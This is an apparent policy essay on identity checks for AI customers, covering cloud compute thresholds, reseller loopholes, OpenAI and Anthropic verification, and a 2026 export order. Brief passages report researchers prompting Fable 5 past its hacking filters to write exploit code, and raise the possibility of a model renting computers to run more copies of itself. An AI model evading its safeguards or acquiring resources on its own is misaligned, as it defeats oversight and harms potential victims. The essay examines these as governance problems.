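Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House have proposed changing antitrust law. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes a defence for developers that share information in good faith about threats such as adversaries stealing, distilling or weaponising American models. A company would have to prove that the defence applied and notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and boycotts would remain illegal.

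That last condition matters for lists of banned users. Providers are exchanging information if one tells the others why it banned the Denver firm and each makes its own decision, but an agreement to refuse everyone on the list comes close to a boycott. One analyst's mistake could then cut the firm off from every leading model. A KYC law that permits sharing should therefore require providers to pass on the evidence along with the name, and to correct the entry everywhere after a successful appeal. The bill also focuses on adversaries, so it probably would not cover a list of ordinary domestic fraudsters.

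### When the provider cannot see the customer

Resellers and cloud marketplaces can hide the Denver firm from the provider altogether. If the firm uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, its requests go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. CNAS also describes routing services such as OpenRouter, which send each request to whichever provider offers the best price or performance. A routing service may present its own credentials, so the provider does not learn who the end user is. It may also split one customer's requests among several providers, so that no provider sees the whole pattern. The routing service has information that could identify the user but has no duty to share it.

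Unauthorised resellers are worse, because their business is hiding customers. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had recorded over 50,000 transactions, and that one relay company listed the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses. Closing accounts one at a time will do little to deter a company that budgets for bans. CNAS recommends enhanced due diligence on any new intermediary that shares staff, payment channels or infrastructure with one the government has blacklisted.

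For the Denver firm, the provider can first check that the reseller is authorised. If it isn't, the provider should refuse the request, even if the firm is honest, and invite the firm to apply through an approved channel. If the reseller is authorised, it can verify the firm's papers while the provider judges the firm's purpose. The provider should then issue the firm a separate access key. Otherwise the reseller could mix the firm's traffic with other customers' traffic, and the provider could not tell whose requests it was permitting.

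Suppose the firm builds a scanning tool on the model and sells it to 300 hospitals. The provider sees one customer, but hundreds of users it does not know now have the restricted ability. The law could require the firm to check its own users, or the provider could approve only a version of the tool limited to scanning each hospital's own network. The limited version seems safer, because a company with twelve employees will not check its users well.

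Even inside one firm, an approved account may have more users than the provider expects. TechRadar notes that support staff, contractors and integration partners can all have access to the system where a restricted model runs. The provider can require the customer to use a separate login for each named employee and to report when somebody joins or leaves. Employees can still share passwords, but a login active in Denver and Singapore on the same afternoon would give the provider a reason to ask about it.

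AI agents complicate this further because the firm may set an agent to work overnight, and that agent may start others that send thousands of requests. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents taking economically significant actions should hold an "A-corp" registration and present credentials that businesses must check, much as banks check customers. A lighter version would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. The proposal concerns agents that deal with other businesses. Within its own service, the provider could more simply treat every agent as acting for the verified customer, give each one a traceable key and hold the customer responsible. The provider would also need a different standard for normal behaviour, since a request rate impossible for a human tester may be routine for an agent.

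The developer of an open-weight model could ask for identification before a download, but the first person to pass the check could post a copy for everyone else. A KYC duty can still apply to companies that run such models for paying customers. CNAS notes that the big American cloud platforms offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as hosted services. For copies on private computers, lawmakers can only decide whether the developer may release the weights.

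### How makers of synthetic DNA check their customers

Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, can check both the laboratory placing an order and the genetic sequence it requests before shipping the DNA. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most screening systems compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. An order for part of a dangerous virus can therefore prompt questions even when the customer has excellent credentials.

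A model provider can also screen requests, but a prompt provides less information than a DNA order. The order specifies the exact product, while a prompt may be one harmless-looking part of a longer plan. A DNA company can also delay a shipment while it calls the laboratory, but chatbot users expect an answer in seconds. Checking customers in advance is therefore more important for AI, at least for abilities that the provider would otherwise withhold.

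According to The Scientist, screening DNA orders becomes less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence but preserves its dangerous function, or helps somebody divide a design into parts that look harmless separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore lists comparing separate orders among DNA companies' duties, along with verifying customers and checking what a sequence does. AI companies share this weakness, and the equivalent for them would be to link requests across accounts and, ideally, across providers, which again depends on the rules for sharing information.

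American rules for DNA screening depend heavily on federal funding. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* identifies the lack of coverage outside federally funded work as a gap. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced on January 29, 2026 would close it by directing the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Companies would also have to support privacy-preserving methods of detecting split orders and undergo a conformity assessment with audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The bill combines customer checks with outside assessment of the companies that perform them, which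 no prominent AI bill does.

### Bills and proposals of 2025 and 2026

None of the prominent federal AI bills of these two years would place the full know-your-customer procedure on model providers. The GUARD Act comes closest to a duty to identify individual users. Its text, as published by Bill Sponsor, provides for checking chatbot users' ages with a government identity document or another commercially reasonable method. The check is meant to keep minors away from AI companions, so it would not screen out an adult hacker.

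Proposals to counter distillation deal more directly with dangerous customers, but they mostly rely on guidance and sanctions. CNAS wants a federal AI centre at NIST to develop best practices, which could include verifying business customers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests that NIST lead work to explore minimum defensive standards. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described such a bill in October. Two other bills would make the government's lists more useful to providers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April, would create a public list of foreign companies that carry out distillation attacks. The Remote Access Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to control access to models over the internet, so that an Entity List entry could stop a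 sale of access.

Most bills on frontier AI call for scrutiny of developers, not their customers. One House bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, borrows the concept of beneficial ownership, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that it applies to the owners of AI developers.

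State law has the same focus. New York's amended RAISE Act covers only companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it excludes resellers that train nothing. The EU's AI Act also concentrates on the models, and requires providers of the riskiest ones to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

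Congress is unlikely to change this before the end of the year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

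## Should the cloud company or the model provider check the customer?

A customer can buy access to a model from its provider, or rent computers from a cloud company and run or train a model there. The provider sees the prompts and the answers. The cloud company usually sees only who is paying, which chips they rent and for how long, but it has this information even when the customer runs an open-weight model that no provider monitors. American rule-makers have mostly focused on checks by the cloud company.

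### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models. They pointed out that US export controls stopped Chinese organisations from buying advanced chips but not from renting them over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals, partly because it would drive customers to other countries' cloud companies. Rented chips are also easier to control than exported ones, because the cloud company can cut off access at any time.

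The check would begin at a threshold of computing power, initially the amount used to train leading models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. A cloud company could apply this threshold without looking at the customer's work, because it already bills by the hour for each chip and can convert those hours into a total number of operations.

Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a common outside estimate for GPT-4, and a start-up rents 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, so the start-up reaches the threshold on day 58. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent, which would come on days 29 and 47. If the cloud company had not completed its checks by day 58, it would end the start-up's access. It would normally know much earlier, because an order worth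 tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team.

The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers, and check these details against government registers. The customer would say broadly what it wanted the computers for and whether it would sublet them. The company would then watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but whose chips showed the pattern of a training run.

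The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and the cloud company would have to report any customer who matched one. A customer might match by appearing on a sanctions list or the Entity List, having strong ties to a country of concern, or using money from an unclear source. A customer might also match by requesting far more computing power than the leading models needed, which could apply to an American developer as easily as a foreign one.

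A report would not automatically end the service, but the regulator could order a cloud company to pause or stop serving a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim wanted a separate change to export rules that would bar companies on the Entity List from renting computing power above the threshold without a licence.

Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines and suggested rewards for whistleblowers. Bank customers also split up payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

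A developer could also train for 50 days with one cloud company, then move the half-trained model to another. To catch this, Egan and Heim suggested that cloud companies compare customer lists using private set intersection, a technique that reveals the names two lists share and hides the rest. They also noted that developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster, which makes splitting a project less attractive.

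American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost much less because only a handful of customers would reach the threshold. That seems right for 2023, but it depends on the threshold staying high. They also hoped the new federal register of company owners would expose shell companies, but the register no longer covers American businesses.

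A bigger difficulty is that some leading developers own their data centres and would be checking themselves. Egan and Heim thought such companies might keep the same records about their own projects, but the government would probably need new powers to require it.

### What cloud companies already know

The scheme relies on cloud companies being able to recognise a large training run. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies probably can. The companies hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They could likely use these to develop ways to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and to count the operations each uses.

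Cloud companies cannot see which data a customer trains on, or whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data hidden from the cloud company, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They wanted cloud companies to protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims and, in some cases, cut off customers who broke the rules. They acknowledged that customers may learn to disguise a training run.

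A threshold designed for training will miss most misuse of finished models. Suppose a hacker rents eight of the start-up's chips for a weekend and uses an open-weight model to help him attack a hospital. In 48 hours the chips perform at most 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about 1/36,000 of the threshold. The cloud company has his payment details and knows that eight chips were busy, but it doesn't receive his prompts. Egan and Heim left the use of finished models out of their scheme.

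### The American rules on foreign cloud customers

The US government first focused on hackers who rent cloud services. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address malicious foreign use of American cloud services. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) began that process in September with a request for public comment.

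President Biden added AI in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 called on cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department combined the two orders in a proposed rule on January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). (The bureau is the part of the department that administers export controls.)

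The proposal would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to have a customer identification programme, though companies could apply for exemptions. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, compared these programmes to those that banks have had for years. The department could also prohibit or restrict cloud services for certain foreign people or places.

The identity check had no computing threshold, so it would have covered a foreigner renting a single server. It would have identified the weekend hacker if he was foreign and used his real name, but it would not have applied to an American. In practice, a cloud company would have had to ask every customer at least enough to find out who was foreign. Egan and Heim had suggested combining the two approaches, with a light check for everybody and full due diligence above a computing threshold.

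Industry opposed the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said the proposal had "fatal flaws" that would harm businesses, users' privacy and national security. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but predicted that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and weaken American cloud companies against foreign competitors.

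The i2Coalition's opposition is unsurprising, since its members would have paid for the checks, but the doubts about effectiveness are harder to dismiss. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) notes that the rule would not have covered American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries. A customer might have avoided the check by renting from one of them.

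The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. Biden's order has since been revoked, so it can no longer support the duty to report training runs. The identity check is based separately on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could still return to it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act addresses the export-control gap that Egan and Heim described. American law lets the government control exports of advanced chips, but when an engineer in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia. The bill would extend those controls to remote access, which CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction.

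According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the government could use the new power where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A foreign customer would then need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). A cloud company would have to identify its customers to comply, so the bill would give it a strong practical reason to carry out KYC checks. The bill would not apply to Americans, and it would do little about foreigners who use uncontrolled chips.

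The House passed the bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which already had a matching bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as still in that committee, with only weeks left before unfinished bills lapse. The government can also restrict access in other ways, as it did with its June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models.

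In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting would help companies that already suspect a customer, but it wouldn't give careless companies a reason to check their customers.

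### How efficiency gains undermine a fixed threshold

Biden's order used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its reporting threshold for AI models, and some later American AI laws use the same figure. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a reason to doubt that threshold in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal that developers pace their work by a measure of how well a model predicts text. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

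In a note that Willison (2025) published, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

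A cloud company's count would also differ from Kaplan's. Egan and Heim estimated that a developer may use two to four times as much computing power on the whole project as on the training itself, because it makes repeated refinements. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train might therefore appear on the cloud bill as 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, enough to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Egan and Heim's original threshold, near GPT-4's level, would cover more of these models. But backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>, so some may fall below the lower threshold too.

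Efficiency gains let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g<sup>t</sup> operations after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that now takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations, using two illustrative rates.

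| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The compute needed to train a model with this capability falls below a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. Cutting the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would delay this by only another 2.1 or 1.3 years. The calculation assumes that all developers have access to the same efficiency improvements. Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret, and some efficiency gains are large only in very large training runs, so an unknown start-up would probably take longer.

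The start-up can save time by building on somebody else's work. If it downloads an open-weight model and trains it further, the cloud company counts only the operations used in the further training, although the original developer may have used 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train the model. Further training can make a model considerably more capable. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The article uses these models as an example of what can be gained from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

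Egan and Heim foresaw the problem and wanted regular reviews of the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than its predecessors needed. They propose that an expert panel make the revisions, and note that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its own threshold without the full Parliament's approval.

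Each reduction in the threshold would subject more customers doing ordinary work to checks, and would make Egan and Heim's claim that the scheme affects only a handful of companies less true. Sacks objected that a proposed 10<sup>25</sup> cutoff for safety rules would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. That objection is weaker for a cloud check, because showing registration papers costs far less than a programme of safety tests.

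Kaplan instead proposes combining tests of what finished models can do with other evidence, such as how well the models can escape monitoring. This would track dangerous abilities more closely than a count of operations, but a cloud company cannot test a model it is not allowed to open, so the developer or an outside assessor would have to run the tests.

### Matching the check to the harm

The model provider should check customers who might use a hosted model for hacking, fraud or weapons. If a scammer writes scripts with Claude, the cloud company's customer is Anthropic, so the cloud company would check Anthropic, find nothing wrong, and never check the scammer.

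Only the cloud company can do much to check a customer who runs an open-weight model on rented machines. The weekend hacker needs just eight chips, so a useful check would have to cover small rentals of AI chips. It would also have to apply to Americans as well as foreigners. A name and a verified payment method would probably be enough for these rentals. If the hospital traced the attack to a rented server, the police could then learn who had rented it, though the check would not reveal the attack itself. A hacker who owns eight chips would escape checks by both the cloud company and the model provider.

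The cloud company should also check the customer when the risk is secret training of a powerful model, and the threshold for that check should fall over time. The same check could matter for AI agents. Egan and Heim raised the possibility that a model might try to rent computers for itself, perhaps to run more copies, and wanted cloud companies to verify that a genuine legal entity stood behind each account. A customer using a stolen company identity could still pass that check.

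Both companies need to check customers to catch distillation, in which a developer trains a copy of a model on the model's outputs. The provider may detect false accounts without learning who is behind them, while the cloud company may know who is renting the chips used to train the copy but not where the training data came from. Comparing the two sets of records would give investigators a better chance of identifying the developer, unless it trained the copy on its own chips.

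The two roles overlap when a cloud company hosts another developer's model and receives the prompts itself, as Amazon does with Claude. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, and a law that gave the duty only to "model providers" could leave these customers unmonitored. A law should instead require the company that receives the prompts to monitor them, and the developer to decide which customers may use the model's most dangerous capabilities.

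## How do AI companies check their customers today, and could they screen by nationality?

OpenAI and Anthropic give most customers access without asking for an identity document. They ask for one when a customer wants certain models or features, or when a routine check flags an account. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

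### Documents for businesses and individuals

OpenAI started its customer checks with developers. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, a process that unlocked advanced models on its developer platform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to help OpenAI block developers who were malicious or based in certain countries, and to tie each developer to one organisation.

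By October 2026 OpenAI had two separate checks, business verification and identity verification. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a product may require one or both. For the business check, a customer gives its legal name and address, describes its activities or intended use of OpenAI, and may have to add a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the customer for risk. The published requirements do not mention beneficial owners, whom a bank would have to identify.

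OpenAI's identity check requires an original government document, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies and digital licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a reseller needs a different willing person or a convincing forgery for each verified account. A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access. OpenAI will not override a result by hand or give details of the decision, though some customers get a second attempt or an appeal. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible for its services.

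Anthropic began checking some users' documents in April 2026 through a contractor, Persona Identities. In June, its page *Identity verification on Claude* described a check for individuals only, which typically took less than five minutes and required a physical photo document and sometimes a live selfie. By August, the company had added a check for organisations, which, according to the updated page, requires the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, along with a photo document from the person applying on its behalf. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

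Anthropic says that users may see the request when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine checks of its platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. It doesn't name the capabilities, which makes the check harder for fraudsters to plan around but also means that honest customers can't tell in advance when they will need a passport.

Anthropic also turns away some companies that have valid documents. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations controlled by owners from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the organisation operates, and covers any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A software firm in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company therefore cannot buy access, even if all its employees are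 Singaporean. The rule does not affect a Chinese citizen who works for a Canadian bank. The business check requires a registration number but not a list of owners, so Anthropic must find hidden owners in some other way.

Google relies more on accounts people already have. To use its Gemini models through the API, a developer must be an adult in a supported country, sign in with a Google account, and add a payment method for paid use. Chinese law requires online services to register users under their real names. Alibaba, for example, sells access to its Qwen models through its cloud business, which asks customers in mainland China to verify themselves with an identity document or a business licence.

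### Trusted access for security work

The fullest checks apply to customers who want help with hacking for defensive purposes. OpenAI launched a pilot programme for them on February 5, 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. Such a request may come from a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI offered to relax its filters for people whose identity it had checked.

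In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared its three levels of access using a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack and offered to write a scanner to detect vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available to a smaller group under stronger verification, wrote a program for attacking the live address and tried it on the test server. OpenAI said this third model was mainly trained to refuse less and was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the extra vetting mostly gave customers permission to do more with similar capabilities.

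The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak, and OpenAI described two tiers at the end of November. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems or on systems whose owner has agreed. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI relaxes the standard safeguards on its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only under Red, and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

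Once a customer has approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and the user must then select it for a request. OpenAI also forbids approved customers from reselling the access or building it into products for outsiders. The Denver firm in the earlier example could apply for Red and use it to test hospitals that had hired it, but it would have to ask about a separate partner programme for its scanning tool.

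OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours well-known security companies. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

To get OpenAI's trusted cyber access, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, Persona verifies applicants using a government document, KYC checks and signals about the health of their device. Members must also log in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that a thief cannot copy by stealing a password. OpenAI first set a deadline of September 1, 2026 for using the keys, then extended it to October 1 for existing members.

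The key protects an account after OpenAI has approved its owner, but it cannot correct a mistaken approval. OpenAI reports in its Daybreak troubleshooting advice that it found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its strongest models for defensive security. The government's June order cut off these vetted partners along with the general public.

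### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

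After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

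It also took effect at once. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic thought the danger was small. It tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger. But if its tests are right, the order did not deprive Chinese intelligence of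 the ability Amazon had reported, because a Chinese company already offered a model with that ability.

The order did cut off some allies. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, mocking a government that would export advanced chips to China but bar the British from American models. But Peter Girnus, a security researcher, argued that Anthropic had invited such treatment by advertising how dangerous its product was.

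In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted organisations named in an annex and "their foreign national employees" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption for organisations covered the roughly 100 vetted ones that Lau and colleagues reported, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and protocols for the models.

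The second letter dropped the nationality test for these customers. A German engineer at an American power company could use Mythos 5 again because her employer was on the list, and no one had to check her passport.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had changed what the model would answer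 and promised to cooperate more closely with the government, but it still did not know most users' nationality.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, binds the company that receives it, and the government does not have to publish a general rule first.

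American law already treats some conversations inside the United States as exports. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague makes a "deemed export" to India. That colleague now has the technology, but someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer while the model stays on Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers.

The bureau had accepted this distinction in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the technology behind it. Mayer Brown points out that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June, and that the Remote Access Security Act, then pending in Congress, would hardly be necessary if the power already existed.

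An essay in the Harvard Law Review also discusses whether a provider has "exported" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. If the answer contains controlled information, such as instructions for making a restricted component, the provider might be exporting that information. This would be a reason to control particular answers, but it would not obviously justify requiring a licence for foreign users who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

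Lutnick's order also appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier controls had dealt with a model's weights or source code. Another new feature was its use of a provision about military intelligence in specific countries to restrict every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for its concern. But that ability is a weak reason to cut off Canadian programmers, even if it is a reason to worry about Russian intelligence.

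In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

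Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in Washington, asked the judge to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. Its complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, which the firm said had always been the question in the case.

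### Partners chosen with the government

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set out a gentler procedure in an executive order of June 2, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. After that, the company releases the model first to "trusted partners", whom it selects with the government. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, may also get access.

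By its own terms, the executive order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Lutnick still required a licence in his letter, relying on export law instead of the order. Developers therefore faced both a voluntary procedure and a much harsher one that the government had just shown it was willing to use.

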